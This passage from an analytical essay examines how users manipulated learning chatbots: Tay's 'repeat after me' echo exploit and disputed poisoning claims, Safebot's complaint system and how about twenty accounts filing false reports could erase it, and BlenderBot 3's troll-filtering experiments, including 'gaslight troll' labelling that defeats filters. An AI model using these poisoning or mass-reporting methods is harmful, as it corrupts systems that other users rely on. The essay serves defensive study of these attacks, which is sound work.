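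There is good evidence that users often dictated Tay's offensive tweets. Davi Ottenheimer, who writes about security, looked through tens of thousands of tweets and concluded that the cause of the objectionable ones was "almost always dictation" (flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me* (2016)). He also quotes The Verge, which searched Tay's tweets and found that many of the nastiest were copies of what users had typed. "Many" is a weaker claim than "almost always", and Ottenheimer posted only a small, non-random sample, so others can't check his proportion. But he and The Verge agree that Tay was repeating users' words, and the threads they read included the users' requests for it to do so.

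It is less clear where the function came from. In Exploring Possibility Space's *Microsoft #TAYFAIL Smoking Gun* (2016), Thomas traced it to AIML, the format in which Wallace wrote ALICE. He found ALICE rules from 2001 with patterns for both "repeat after me" and "repeat this", and inferred that Microsoft had used ALICE or a similar library and failed to remove an old rule. When he tried the phrases on a public copy of ALICE, "repeat this" returned his words, but "repeat after me", the phrase that worked on Tay, returned only three dots. In the rules file, the reply to that phrase was a request to stop playing word games. His guess is reasonable, because chatbots had had echo commands for at least fifteen years, but Ottenheimer goes too far in calling it "scientific proof", since Thomas admitted that he had never seen Tay's code.

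*TayAndYou*, an analysis on the site Smerity.com, notes that users could also exploit a feature that did not involve learning. Tay recognised faces in photographs and replied with one of a small number of remarks, so users could presumably choose a photograph that made the remark offensive.

### Replies that nobody dictated

Tay wrote some offensive replies that users had not told it to repeat. In the best-known one, a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, and Tay answered that he had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". Tay also posted both admiring and transphobic remarks about Caitlyn Jenner, a transgender American celebrity. Nobody had asked it to repeat either kind of remark, according to The Verge's report, which Zeus News reproduces.

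The usual explanation is that Tay had picked up such language from its attackers. Ethics Unwrapped's *A.I. & Trust* (2025), a teaching case from the University of Texas, gives an example that seems to fit. A user told Tay that Jews had probably carried out the attacks of 11 September 2001, and Tay soon tweeted that they had. MIT Technology Review's *How to Fix Microsoft’s Offensive Chatbot* (2016) states that Microsoft built the system to incorporate text from its interactions with users, although the article objects to calling this "learning".

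Even if Tay could incorporate users' text, it may not have done so in 16 hours, or may not have used one person's text in replies to another. Tay's website promised, in part, that talking to Tay would make the experience more personal "for you". If Tay mostly remembered things about each user separately, like an AIML bot that uses the *learn* tag, trolls could spoil their own conversations with it but not other people's.

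The September 11 tweet has other possible explanations. People had been posting that conspiracy theory on Twitter for years, so Tay could have got it from the data Microsoft used to build the bot, or someone else could have dictated it. *TayAndYou* argues that Tay was "toxic before human contact" and may not have learned anything after its release. According to this analysis, most of the replies that attracted attention, clever or offensive, were almost exact copies of older tweets. The page offers thin evidence for this, showing only one witty reply and the month-old tweet it duplicates. Still, a word-for-word match with an older tweet is better evidence of a reply's source than anyone has produced for learning during the attack.

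The analysis assumes that Tay was a neural network that had memorised its training data, but a retrieval chatbot would produce the same copies. An anonymous commenter on Thomas's blog, who claimed to have worked on Tay at an early stage, said Tay was a search engine. Nobody has confirmed this.

Thomas offers another explanation for the Gervais reply. He thinks the program linked Hitler, totalitarianism and atheism because they occur together in a large body of text, then put them into a ready-made sentence about a person learning something from its inventor. He suggests that if Tay had been asked whether Gervais was a Christian, it might have said that Gervais had learned religion from Jesus. If he is right, Tay could have produced the reply by clumsily combining ordinary material, without any attacker.

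Thomas at first believed that the dictated sentences went into Tay's language system, where it could reuse them. Later that day he searched for cases where Tay had repeated a dictated sentence without being asked to, found none, and withdrew the claim. He searched alone for a few hours while Microsoft was deleting many of the tweets, so he could easily have missed something. He also says that users baited Tay for nearly six hours before anyone found the echo command, and that this had not poisoned it. If he is right, Tay was not learning quickly from what people said to it, although it could have been saving their messages for later training.

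On the public evidence, many of Tay's worst tweets repeated what users had written, but it also produced some offensive replies unprompted. Those may have come from its original data as easily as from the attack. Someone with Microsoft's logs could find out by checking whether the unprompted replies resembled that day's user messages or the material Tay had before the launch. Microsoft doesn't appear to have published such a comparison.

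### How Tay became a standard example of data poisoning

Later accounts are much more certain. Microsoft's *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020) announced a catalogue of attacks on machine learning, which Microsoft and MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, released that October with contributions from 11 organisations. The catalogue's entry on Tay, which survives in Hack Liberty's *Case Studies Page*, states as fact that users poisoned the bot's training data. It cites an article in the magazine IEEE Spectrum and Lee's apology, but the apology never mentions training data.

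MITRE's later version combines echoing and learning. According to the copy in PromptRiskDB, attackers used "repeat after me" to skew Tay's dataset, and Tay then repeated the language to innocent users. This could have happened, since a bot that saves its conversations would save the dictated sentence as something it had said, and might say it again. But Thomas made the same claim and then withdrew it for lack of examples. By July 2026 the Israeli security think tank INSS (2026) was listing Tay first among prominent real-world cases of data poisoning.

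Microsoft helped write the original catalogue, and Dark Reading's *Microsoft & Others Catalog Threats to Machine Learning Systems* reports that it drew on its experience with Tay. The entry may therefore rest on Microsoft's internal knowledge, which would be a good reason to believe it, but neither of the entry's cited sources contains that knowledge.

The answer affects how a developer can prevent a repeat. A developer can stop a bot from echoing users by removing one rule. If users have changed what the bot says to strangers, the developer also has to find the material they supplied and undo its effect. Weeks and colleagues later studied this problem in the laboratory.

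### Whether Microsoft should have expected it

Lee accepted "full responsibility for not seeing this possibility ahead of time". He said in his defence that Microsoft had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had made a critical oversight about this specific attack. Critics thought the general outcome was obvious. The Future of Life Institute's *Tay the Racist Chatbot* (2016) called it "all but inevitable" given how many people on Twitter say racist things. Caroline Sinders, quoted in New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm*, said a bot has a design flaw if anyone can teach it to be racist.

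Microsoft had foreseen some of the trouble. Thomas found that Tay had a special rule for Gamergate, an online harassment campaign that mainly targeted women in the video game industry. Tay still insulted a female game developer. In *Tay, This Week's It Bot*, Ftrain asks why there was no similar filter for Hitler, and guesses that it never occurred to Microsoft's staff that people would train Tay to talk that way.

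An earlier chatbot bears on whether Microsoft should have foreseen this kind of manipulation. In 2014 Anthony Garvan made Bot or Not?, a game that matched each player with a random partner and asked the player to guess whether the partner was human. The bot learned from its earlier conversations. After the game became popular on Reddit, Garvan tested the bot by saying hi, and it replied with a racial slur. He found that some players had worked out that the bot would eventually reuse their phrases, and that "a handful of people" had sent it many racist messages, according to NDTV's *Not Just Microsoft's Tay*, a reprint from The Washington Post. Garvan removed the slurs and changed the game to mildly tease anyone who tried to put them back, which at least partly fixed the problem.

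This partly supports the critics, because if a handful of players would do this to a small game, Microsoft could expect worse on Twitter, where Tay was far more visible and had a large company behind it. But Garvan's account appeared on the Thursday after Tay's launch, too late to serve as a warning. The methods also differed, since Garvan's players exploited the way Bot or Not? learned from conversation, while the best-documented attack on Tay used an echo command.

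There was a closer and more public precedent for the echoing. In 2015 Coca-Cola ran a Twitter campaign that automatically turned people's messages into cheerful pictures made of text. A staff member at the news site Gawker got Coca-Cola's account to publish a white nationalist slogan in the shape of a balloon dog. Gawker then built a bot that supplied passages from Hitler's *Mein Kampf*, and Coca-Cola's account republished several before the company ended the campaign. Thai users had also filled SimSimi with insults before Tay launched. Lee may well have been right that nobody at Microsoft had thought of the particular phrase, but the idea of making a company's automated account say something vile was not new.

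Thomas's criticism is more modest. He thinks an ordinary software review should have found and removed the echo function, even if none of the reviewers had experience with trolls. He acknowledges that he is only guessing about how Microsoft worked, but his guess would explain how the company could run user studies and stress tests and still miss a one-line command.

### Zo and Microsoft's later advice

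Microsoft released its next English-speaking chatbot, Zo, on the messaging app Kik in December 2016. Microsoft (2016) said Zo was built on the technology behind XiaoIce and its Japanese chatbot, Rinna, and would later come to Skype and Facebook Messenger. The move from public tweets to a messaging app removed much of the reward for an echo attack, because a user who tricked the bot no longer got a public post from a Microsoft account.

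Zo also avoided certain subjects. TechCentral.ie's *Microsoft’s new Zo chatbot dodges politics, doesn’t always make sense* (2016) reports that, when tested, Zo refused to talk about politics, even after a casual mention of a conversation between Donald Trump and Taiwan's leader. Avoiding subjects keeps a bot away from many things that could embarrass its owner, but it also stops harmless conversations and wouldn't catch an insult about a private person.

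After Tay, Microsoft said in a statement quoted by PYMNTS that its chatbot Zo still "learns from human interactions" but has "strong checks and balances in place to protect her from exploitation". The company didn't explain in the statement what these were, or whether one user's messages could affect Zo's replies to another.

Microsoft's *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* tells engineers to assume that somebody has poisoned their training data, to learn to detect and recover from malicious entries, and to track where the data came from. For a chatbot that learns from the public, this would mean recording which user supplied each example, so that its operator could find and remove everything a hostile account had contributed.

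## Safebot: letting users report bad replies

A chatbot that stores whole replies can easily record who taught each one, a practice Microsoft's engineers later recommended for training data. Merav Chkroun and Amos Azaria of Ariel University in Israel built their research chatbot, Safebot, around such a record. When a user objects to a reply, Safebot can delete it, count it against the person who taught it, and refuse similar replies from then on, all without a moderator.

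Chkroun and Azaria first described Safebot in *Did I Say Something Wrong?* (2018), a two-page abstract with a test on four people. *A Safe Collaborative Chatbot for Smart Home Assistants* (2021) is a fuller version with a larger experiment. Chkroun and Azaria thought that inspecting every new reply by hand would be too much work, and that malicious users would find ways around keyword lists and other fixed rules, so they had users judge the replies.

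Safebot starts with no replies and learns only through explicit teaching, so a user who swears at it in conversation doesn't teach it to swear.

### Four datasets and three states

Safebot's main response dataset holds question-and-answer pairs, each with the user who taught it and the date. A malicious dataset holds replies that users have reported as offensive, along with who taught and who reported each one. A criticism dataset lists things people say when they object to a reply, such as "That was not nice". A fourth dataset helps Safebot interpret users' answers to its questions, such as "cancel".

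Users fill the first two datasets but cannot change the other two. To build the criticism dataset, Chkroun and Azaria asked 50 people how they would tell a chatbot that it had offended them or had said something unrelated. This produced 527 phrases, and the researchers kept the 441 that at least two of three judges considered relevant.

Safebot compares sentence vectors of 512 numbers each, which it gets from a ready-made network called the Universal Sentence Encoder. For two sentences with vectors *a* and *b*, the cosine distance is

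$$d(a,b) = 1 - \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

A distance of 0 means that the vectors point in the same direction, and a distance near 1 means that the sentences have little in common. "Do you have hobbies?" and "Are there any hobbies that you enjoy?" are 0.1725 apart, while "Do you have hobbies?" and "Any plans for tonight?" are 0.668 apart. After trying thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9, Chkroun and Azaria settled on 0.3. Safebot can therefore use its answer about hobbies for the second wording but not for the question about tonight. (At one point they write that Safebot gives up when the distance is *below* the threshold, but their examples only make sense if it gives up when the distance is above it.)

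Safebot is always in one of three states. In the interactive state, it answers with the reply stored for the question closest to the user's message. If no question is close enough, it asks the user for a suitable reply and enters the learning state. A complaint can move it to the investigation state, where it finds out what was wrong with its last reply.

Users can teach Safebot a reply only when it has no close match for a question, so each question has only one reply. Whoever answers first sets the reply until somebody gets it removed, so an attacker can't outvote ordinary users by teaching an insult ten times.

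In the more open 2018 version, users could type an instruction of the form "If I say this, say that" at any time, even for a question that already had a reply. After one person had taught it to answer "Where do you live?" with "I live inside this laptop", the next could teach it "I live in hell". Chkroun and Azaria dropped these instructions because people found them surprisingly hard to write. They plan to bring them back for experienced users, which would also let attackers target questions that already have a reply.

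### What happens to a hostile reply

One participant in the 2021 experiment taught the bot to answer "I think blue is a terrible color" with "I think you are a terrible human." Suppose someone teaches Safebot the same reply.

The first user makes the remark about blue. Safebot has no stored question within 0.3 of it, so it asks the user what it should have said. The user types "You should say" followed by the insult, and a simple parser removes those first three words. Safebot then searches the main and malicious datasets for the reply most similar to the insult. If that reply is in the main dataset, Safebot saves the remark and the insult as a pair under this user's name.

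A second user later remarks that blue is an awful colour, and Safebot replies with the insult. The user types "Watch your language!" The phrase closest to this sentence is in the criticism dataset, so Safebot treats the sentence as a complaint. If the insult doesn't have a long record of use, Safebot enters the investigation state, checks that the user objects to the reply, and asks whether it was very inappropriate or just unrelated.

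If the second user calls the reply unrelated, Safebot deletes the pair. If they call it offensive, Safebot also adds the reply to the malicious dataset and marks the first user as malicious. In both cases, it invites the second user to teach it a better reply.

A third user then tries to teach "You are an awful person" as the answer to another question. If the nearest existing reply is now the one in the malicious dataset, Safebot rejects the new one and warns the user that it looks inappropriate. Once a user has tried to teach three different replies that Safebot classifies as malicious, it stops accepting replies from that user. When it has no answer, it changes the subject instead of asking for one.

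This would have been an improvement for SimSimi's victims. The Irish mother who complained faced delays and fees, whereas a Safebot user can complain for free in the chat. She would also have had to find only one insult under each form of her daughter's name, instead of perhaps ten.

The check on new replies is weaker. It depends on which dataset contains the nearest existing reply, and Chkroun and Azaria mention no limit on how near that reply has to be. While the malicious dataset is empty, Safebot accepts everything. Later, insults that nobody has reported remain in the main dataset and make similar insults more likely to be accepted. Safebot may also refuse a harmless reply on a new subject because the nearest reply is an old insult in the malicious dataset.

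Safebot also compares only the replies, not the questions, a limitation it shares with SimSimi's raters. After Safebot deletes an insult about a pupil, her name has no reply again, so Safebot asks the next classmate who types her name to supply one.

### Protection against false complaints

A hostile user can also report good replies. Chkroun and Azaria's main protection against this is a counter for each reply, which goes up by 1 whenever Safebot uses the reply without criticism and down by 10 whenever somebody complains. Safebot investigates a reply only when its counter reaches zero. It therefore takes four complaints to trigger an investigation of a reply that 35 people have accepted without comment, but only one for a new reply.

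How unpopular does a reply have to be before the counter falls? If a share *q* of the people who receive it complain, the average change per use is

$$(1-q) - 10q = 1 - 11q$$

which is negative only if *q* is greater than 1/11, or about 9%. Suppose that a reply offends one person in twenty. There is a 43% chance that somebody complains during its first eleven uses, when a single complaint still starts an investigation. If nobody does, the counter rises by about 45 for every hundred uses, and the complaints will probably never catch up.

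This works well for a joke that a few people dislike, but badly for an insult whose audience enjoys it. If thirty pupils type a classmate's name, laugh and move on, the counter reaches 30, and the classmate then has to complain three times before Safebot asks her what is wrong. The person who taught the insult could raise the counter further by typing the name repeatedly, since Chkroun and Azaria describe no limit on how much one user can add to it.

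They similarly assume that replies which have lasted without complaint are more likely to be safe, and so suggest that children could use a slightly older version of Safebot. That is reasonable for common questions, but an insult attached to a private person's name could go unreported for months because hardly anyone types the name. Another proposal is to let users restrict Safebot to replies taught by their friends. This would keep out strangers, but in Ireland the insults seem to have come largely from pupils who knew the victims.

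A second protection limits the damage one user's reports can do. Only the first reply that a user reports as offensive goes into the malicious dataset. Safebot removes later ones from the main dataset, apparently up to ten per user, but doesn't use them to screen new replies. Someone who reports "I'm fine, thank you" and nine other ordinary replies can therefore delete all ten but add only one to the malicious dataset.

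One wrong example can still do some harm. If "I'm fine, thank you" is in the malicious dataset, Safebot may reject similar pleasantries from other users, and an honest user who tries three of them loses the right to teach.

Chkroun and Azaria give two different rules for when Safebot removes everything a user has taught. In their description of the three states, this happens after the user has been marked as malicious three times. In their list of protections, it happens after different users have marked two of the person's replies. The 2018 abstract also uses three, so the first rule may be left over from the earlier design. Or both rules may apply, with three marks needed if they all come from one person. Under the second rule, two people who each make one false report can erase everything a third person has taught.

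The counters also don't seem to protect against this kind of removal. If someone has taught one very popular reply and two rarely used ones, false reports about the two rarely used replies should be enough to remove all three.

### What the experiments found

In the 2018 test, four people used Safebot one after another. The first taught it 15 ordinary replies. The second, whose job was to make it rude, added 52 more, most of them offensive. The third chatted without special instructions. She received several insults and complained, and Safebot moved the insults to the malicious dataset. She enjoyed this and said it made her feel "like I have a mission". The fourth tried to teach Safebot two offensive replies, and it refused one. Two attempts are too few to estimate how often the filter works.

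For the 2021 experiment, Chkroun and Azaria recruited 192 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. They asked each person to type at least ten sentences and said they could play a nasty user. The first 93 talked to a version without the investigation state, called the reckless-bot, and taught it 564 question-and-answer pairs. The researchers copied these pairs into Safebot so both bots had the same replies, good and bad. They then randomly assigned 52 of the remaining people to Safebot and 47 to the reckless-bot.

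Safebot started with an empty database, yet it lacked a suitable reply to only 33% of sentences in a conversation in the first phase and 26.5% in the second. The first four people taught it 22 replies, which it went on to use 314 times, while later replies were much less useful. An early attacker could therefore reach far more people than a late one.

Afterwards the subjects rated their agreement with six statements on a scale from 1 to 7:

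| Statement about the chatbot | Safebot | Reckless-bot |
|---|---|---|
| The interaction was interesting | 5.40 | 4.79 |
| The interaction was enjoyable | 5.35 | 4.72 |
| It is smart | 4.23 | 3.79 |
| It used offensive or spiteful language or hate speech | 2.11 | 1.74 |
| It used meaningless responses | 3.75 | 3.85 |
| It felt like chatting with a real human | 2.92 | 2.48 |

Only the first two differences are statistically significant. Because the researchers assigned people at random and gave both bots the same replies, the investigation state probably made Safebot more interesting and enjoyable. This may be because it gave people more to do, rather than because the language was cleaner. Safebot reacts when someone tells it off, then asks for a better answer, and the woman in the 2018 test liked that part.

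The reckless-bot scored slightly better than Safebot on offensive language, the rating that matters most for a safety feature. Chkroun and Azaria suggest that people using Safebot spent more time discussing each offensive reply, while people using the reckless-bot changed the subject. They also point to trend lines, which show Safebot becoming less offensive as more people used it and the reckless-bot becoming more offensive.

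The trend lines are hard to interpret. Safebot's average was higher even though its line fell, and the reckless-bot's was lower even though its line rose, so the lines must have been furthest apart at the start, when the two bots had identical replies. Something other than the stored replies must have caused that gap. It may have been chance, since each group had only about fifty people, or, as the researchers suspect, Safebot may have drawn attention to bad replies by asking about them. Either cause could also explain part of Safebot's later fall. Chkroun and Azaria report no statistical test of the trends.

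The bigger problem was a shortage of hostile users. Only 16 of the 192 people accepted the invitation to be malicious, and one wrote, "I am not going to teach a computer offensive or derogatory speech." Users of Safebot correctly marked nine replies as offensive and five as unrelated, and Safebot removed everything taught by two users after repeated reports. Chkroun and Azaria don't report how many offensive replies people saw and ignored, how many harmless ones they reported, or how many new replies the filter refused. Without those numbers, we can't tell what share of hostile material Safebot catches or how much good material it loses.

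I read the experiment as good evidence that ordinary people can teach a chatbot from scratch and will report some bad replies without being trained to, but as weak evidence that reporting makes the chatbot less offensive.

### Coordinated false reporting

No one in the experiment was assigned to file false complaints, although Chkroun and Azaria had warned in 2018 that even a few users doing so could make Safebot "forget all it has learned".

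By a rough calculation, attackers could delete all 564 pairs from the first phase with about twenty accounts, if the counters are near zero and each account can remove ten replies. Deleting the pairs one at a time would take 57 accounts. Fewer are needed because 93 people taught the pairs, about six each, and under the two-reply rule two accounts can erase everything that ten people have taught. In practice, the attackers would need some luck or more reports, because users can't see who taught which reply, and popular replies have higher counters.

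The attackers may not need to report replies as offensive. The limit of ten applies to replies reported as malicious, and Chkroun and Azaria mention no limit on reporting replies as unrelated. Reporting a reply as unrelated also deletes the pair, and Safebot then invites the user who reported it to teach a new reply. An attacker can therefore use a false report to replace a reply that somebody else taught.

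Twenty accounts is a small number for social media. Meta, which owns Facebook, uses the term "mass reporting" for coordinated abuse of its reporting systems to get accounts or posts taken down. *Meta's Adversarial Threat Report* (Gleicher, 2021) describes a network in Vietnam that falsely reported activists and other critics of the government. Its members used mostly real and duplicate accounts to submit hundreds, sometimes thousands, of complaints against their targets.

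One remedy is to have a person check each report before removing anything. Yahoo Answers, where users answered each other's questions, did this. According to *The Social World of Content Abusers in Community Question Answering* (2015), its inspectors usually dealt with a valid report within a day, and most reports were valid even though the site didn't penalise false ones. Safebot acts faster and needs no staff, but nobody would notice if twenty accounts reported a harmless reply such as "I'm fine, thank you".

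It takes less work to check a few reports and use the results to decide whose other reports to trust. Tschiatschek, Singla and colleagues (2017), in *Fake News Detection in Social Networks via Crowd Signals*, simulated this for users who flag false news stories. Experts checked five stories per round, and the program used their verdicts to estimate how accurate each user was. The program remained effective when most users were hostile, whereas a version that gave every user's flags equal weight got worse as the share of honest users fell.

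Chkroun and Azaria suggest a similar approach for a large-scale Safebot. Paid or volunteer reviewers would judge suspicious users, and a program would learn from the reviewers' decisions. The program could consider how often a person reports replies as offensive. But the simulated users had a fixed level of accuracy, while a real attacker could report honestly for a few weeks before starting to lie.

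## BlenderBot 3: learning from helpful users and discounting hostile ones

Meta took on the problem of deciding whose feedback to trust when thousands of strangers supply it, which Chkroun and Azaria had left for a larger Safebot. On 5 August 2022, it put BlenderBot 3 on a public website for adults in the United States. The model had 175 billion parameters, could search the internet, and stored notes about each user. Users could rate each message thumbs up or thumbs down and, after a thumbs down, pick a reason such as off-topic, nonsensical or rude. Meta planned to retrain the model on the conversations and ratings, release the new version, and repeat the process.

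This approach combines dialog-based learning with preference feedback, and it gave Meta time to screen the material before each round of training. According to Meta AI's *BlenderBot 3* (2022), users also had to agree not to deliberately provoke the bot into making offensive statements.

The bot still made offensive statements within days. *Meta asked users to test its A.I. chatbot* (Hearing, 2022) reported that it had repeated stereotypes about Jewish people and gave uncertain answers about whether Joe Biden was president. It probably didn't learn this from other users, since Meta reported no retraining in those first days. More likely sources are Meta's original training data, the bot's web searches, and what the person in the same conversation had typed.

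Joelle Pineau, who ran Meta's fundamental AI research, defended the demo in a note that Meta AI added to its announcement. She wrote that it had already collected 70,000 conversations and that users had flagged only 0.11% of the bot's responses as inappropriate. That figure is a weak measure of how many responses were inappropriate, because three quarters of the participants gave no feedback. When paid crowdworkers later read a sample of the bot's messages, they judged 1.1% inappropriate, about ten times the share that users flagged.

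### What people typed and how they rated

The crowdworkers' figure comes from *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023), Meta's main report on the trial. By then people had shared more than 353,000 conversations and 155,000 pieces of feedback. The researchers analysed 227,637 conversations from the first fifteen weeks.

They called a conversation adversarial if Meta's safety classifier, a program that labels messages safe or unsafe, had flagged more than 5% of its messages. About 26% of conversations met this test. It is a loose one, since the average conversation had about 23 messages and two flagged messages were therefore enough, and Xu and colleagues admit that the split is fairly arbitrary. Still, the two groups differed a lot when crowdworkers judged them:

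| Type of conversation | People's messages rated good | People's messages rated inappropriate | Bot's messages rated good | Bot's messages rated inappropriate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.4% | 4.8% | 85.5% | 0.59% |
| Adversarial | 45.5% | 23.0% | 77.2% | 2.4% |

The bot behaved better than the people in both groups, so implicit learning from them should have made it worse, and it did. When Xu and colleagues trained a smaller version, with 3 billion parameters, on everything people had typed, the share of its replies that an automatic judge rated good fell from about 83% to 79%.

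The share of hostile users also depended on how people had heard about the bot. Before the launch, Meta tested it on a small group recruited through advertisements, who provoked it much less. After the press coverage, many people wanted to talk about divisive politics, Facebook, and Meta's chief executive. A developer who measures hostility in an unpublicized pilot may therefore badly underestimate how much there will be after a public launch.

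Users' ratings were more useful than their messages, but still unreliable. Crowdworkers approved of 89.7% of the replies that users had liked, 82.5% of unrated replies, and 45.8% of those that users had flagged as inappropriate. Some of this disagreement must be sincere, since a remark can offend the person it was addressed to without bothering a crowdworker. Even in adversarial conversations, crowdworkers approved of liked replies somewhat more often than unrated ones (80.9% against 76.6%), so many people who were rude to the bot seem to have rated it sincerely.

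### What retraining gained

Users had rated only about 4.5% of the bot's messages. To use the rest, Xu and colleagues trained a classifier, known as a reward model, to predict whether a person would call a reply good.

A reward model trained on 94,428 of the users' ratings was right 80.7% of the time. The researchers then dropped users whose ratings disagreed too often with a model's predictions, and accuracy rose to 82.0%. Training on 22,928 ratings by crowdworkers gave 88.8%, and both sources together gave 89.2%. Replacing the users' ratings with a quarter as many from paid crowdworkers thus raised accuracy about six times as much as filtering out suspicious users. Crowdworkers also labelled the test messages, which favors the model trained on their ratings a little, but I doubt this explains the whole difference.

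The researchers used the reward model and an updated safety classifier to sort the bot's old replies into good and bad. They trained the chatbot on the good replies in the ordinary way and on the bad replies with a method called Cringe loss. For each token in a bad reply, this method picks another token to which the model also assigns a high probability, and trains the model to favor that token over the original. The researchers also discarded well-rated replies from any user whose conversations contained unsafe messages.

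After three rounds of this, crowdworkers rated 94.4% of the replies good, compared with 85.3% for the original model. Meta called the new version BlenderBot 3x. Visitors to the public site gave a thumbs up to 3.47% of its messages, compared with 2.12% before. But the crowdworkers' test used 213 conversations that Meta had chosen because their contexts were safe, so the improvement in their ratings mostly reflects better replies in ordinary chat.

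The 3-billion-parameter version provides better evidence about hostile conversations. Training on good and bad replies did not make it safer, and the share of safe replies in the most adversarial conversations fell from 64.2% to 59.8%. Xu and colleagues then added examples in which the bot answers a hostile message by calling the subject sensitive and proposing another. When they used a single fixed sentence for this, the bot also used it to avoid harmless questions, and its quality score fell from 90.4% to 39.7%. They fixed this by making the sentence mention the subject and by penalising its use in harmless conversations. Quality returned to 90.4%, and 99.6% of replies in the most adversarial conversations were safe. But they used the same classifier to choose the training examples and assess the results, so human judges might well have found more unsafe replies.

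Meta does not appear to have announced an end to the trial. The 2023 report, which seems to be Meta's last account of the trial, describes tests of BlenderBot 3x on the public site. Meta also removed identifying details from the shared conversations and released them for other researchers to study.

### Helpers and six kinds of troll

The filter that raised the reward model's accuracy to 82.0% comes from a companion study by some of the same researchers. *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022) divides users into helpers, who give correct feedback, and trolls, who don't.

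With real users, nobody can be sure who is lying, so Ju and colleagues simulated theirs. They took messages that crowdworkers had already labelled safe or unsafe, assigned about ten to each simulated user, and changed some of the trolls' labels. A model learned to tell safe from unsafe using 200 of these messages, so each run had only about twenty users, half of them trolls. The researchers then tested the model on 1,000 correctly labelled messages, 100 of them unsafe. They averaged the error rates for safe and unsafe messages, so a model that called everything safe would have a 50% error rather than 10%.

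The trolls came in six types. "Difficult" messages are ones that crowdworkers wrote to fool a classifier, such as abuse without swear words.

| Type | What the troll supplies | Error with standard training | Error with troll data removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard troll | Ordinary messages, 80% with the wrong label | 31% | 8% |
| Master troll | Difficult messages, 80% with the wrong label | 29% | 5% |
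| Lazy troll | Ordinary messages, 80% with a random label | 16% | 6% |
| Safe troll | Messages of all kinds, all marked safe | 21% | 6% |
| Unsafe troll | Messages of all kinds, all marked unsafe | 22% | 5% |
| Gaslight troll | Difficult abusive messages only, all marked safe | 21% | 5% |

With helpers only, the error was 4%. Standard trolls raised it to 31%, because half the users mislabelled 80% of their messages, making about 40% of all labels wrong. The last column gives the error after the researchers removed the trolls' data, using their knowledge of who had lied. No real developer has that knowledge, so this error is roughly the lowest a filter could achieve. With standard trolls it was 8%, higher than the 4% with helpers only, because the model had less data to learn from.

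### Judging messages and judging users

The simplest filters look at one message at a time. Ju and colleagues call the main one per-example removal, and it works like this:

1. Split the training messages into several parts.
2. For each part, train a model on all the other parts and use it to predict the labels of the messages in that part.
3. Remove every message whose predicted label differs from the user's label.
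4. Train the final model on the messages that remain.

The method depends on the first models learning mostly correct labels, so that they disagree with trolls more often than with helpers. It cut the error from 31% to 19% against standard trolls. Flipping the suspicious labels instead of removing the messages gave an error of 23%. Soft bootstrapping, which trains the model on a blend of the user's label and the model's own prediction, gave 24%.

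Per-user removal starts from the same predictions but calculates how often each user disagrees with them, and removes everything from users whose share of disagreements is above a threshold. This in effect judges users by their agreement with other people, because the model's predictions are based on what it learned from the others. The agreement may not be entirely with others, though, because Ju and colleagues don't mention keeping a user's messages together in step 1, so a model that checks one of a troll's labels may have learned from the troll's other labels. On its own, this method gave an error of 23%, worse than judging single messages. It removes a troll's correct labels along with the wrong ones, and it keeps all the wrong labels of any troll who stays under the threshold.

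The best result against standard trolls, 12%, came from removing the worst users completely, then removing individual suspicious messages from everyone else.

Ju and colleagues also tried a trust score, in a method they call soft per-user robust removal, or Soft PURR. For a message *x*, let *f*(*x*) be the probability that the checking model gives to the label the user chose. Let *g* be the average of *f* over the same user's other messages. Then

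$$\text{score}(x) = \alpha f(x) + (1-\alpha)\,g$$

and the method removes *x* if its score is below a threshold. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the message itself counts compared with the user's record. At α = 1 only the message counts. (The paper gives α = 0 for this case, which contradicts its own formula.)

In an example with α = 0.5 and a threshold of 0.5, a helper and a troll both mark the same backhanded compliment as safe, and the checking model gives "safe" a probability of 0.45. The helper's four other labels have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.8, which average 0.8. The helper's copy scores 0.5 × 0.45 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.625, so Soft PURR keeps it. The troll's other labels have probabilities of 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.9, which average 0.375, so the troll's copy scores about 0.41 and is removed. Per-example removal would have removed both copies, since the model gave "unsafe"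 a slightly higher probability. Soft PURR still keeps the troll's one sensible label, which has a probability of 0.9 and scores 0.58.

These are the error rates for the four removal methods:

| Users | Single messages | Whole users | Both | Soft PURR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpers only | 5% | 6% | 5% | 4% |
| With standard trolls | 19% | 23% | 12% | 15% |
| With master trolls | 18% | 23% | 11% | 14% |
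| With lazy trolls | 8% | 13% | 8% | 9% |
| With safe trolls | 20% | 20% | 10% | 17% |
| With unsafe trolls | 21% | 21% | 10% | 21% |
| With gaslight trolls | 31% | 38% | 28% | 30% |

The filters discard a lot of good material. Against standard trolls, the combined method found 83% of the troll examples, but 46% of the examples it removed were not troll examples. If the count refers to mislabelled messages, about 80 of the 200 labels were wrong. The method would then remove roughly 66 of those and 57 correct ones, leaving 77 messages, 14 of them with wrong labels. The share of wrong labels would fall from 40% to 18%, which was evidently worth losing more than half of the data.

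Standard trolls do the most damage when there is no filter, but gaslight trolls are the hardest to filter out. Against them, no method brought the error below the 21% of standard training, and all four in the table made it worse. The helpers in this experiment write ordinary messages, so the only examples of cleverly worded abuse come from gaslight trolls, who mark all of it safe. The checking model learns from these examples to mark such messages safe too, so its labels match theirs. Per-example removal found only 12% of the troll examples, and most of the examples it removed were fine.

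Removing whole users gave the oddest result. This method removed 63% of the gaslight trolls' examples and nothing from other users, yet the error rose to 38%. Ju and colleagues don't explain why. It may have to do with the 24 extra messages they used to tune each model, since trolls had labelled some of those too.

This weakness matters because real users can behave like gaslight trolls. The pupils who taught SimSimi a remark about a classmate's grades wrote abuse with no obvious warning signs, and they would presumably have called it harmless.

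The researchers also tried their methods on 527 messages that people had typed to BlenderBot 3. Soft PURR found poor or abusive messages better than a filter that looked at each message alone. An existing safety classifier scored the messages, so the result means that people who send one bad message tend to send others. The test involved no ratings, so it didn't measure how well the method detects a false thumbs up. The later test on real ratings, where the filter gained 1.3 percentage points, came closer to measuring that. The gain may have been small because most of the ratings were sincere, which left little to remove.

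### New accounts and colluding accounts

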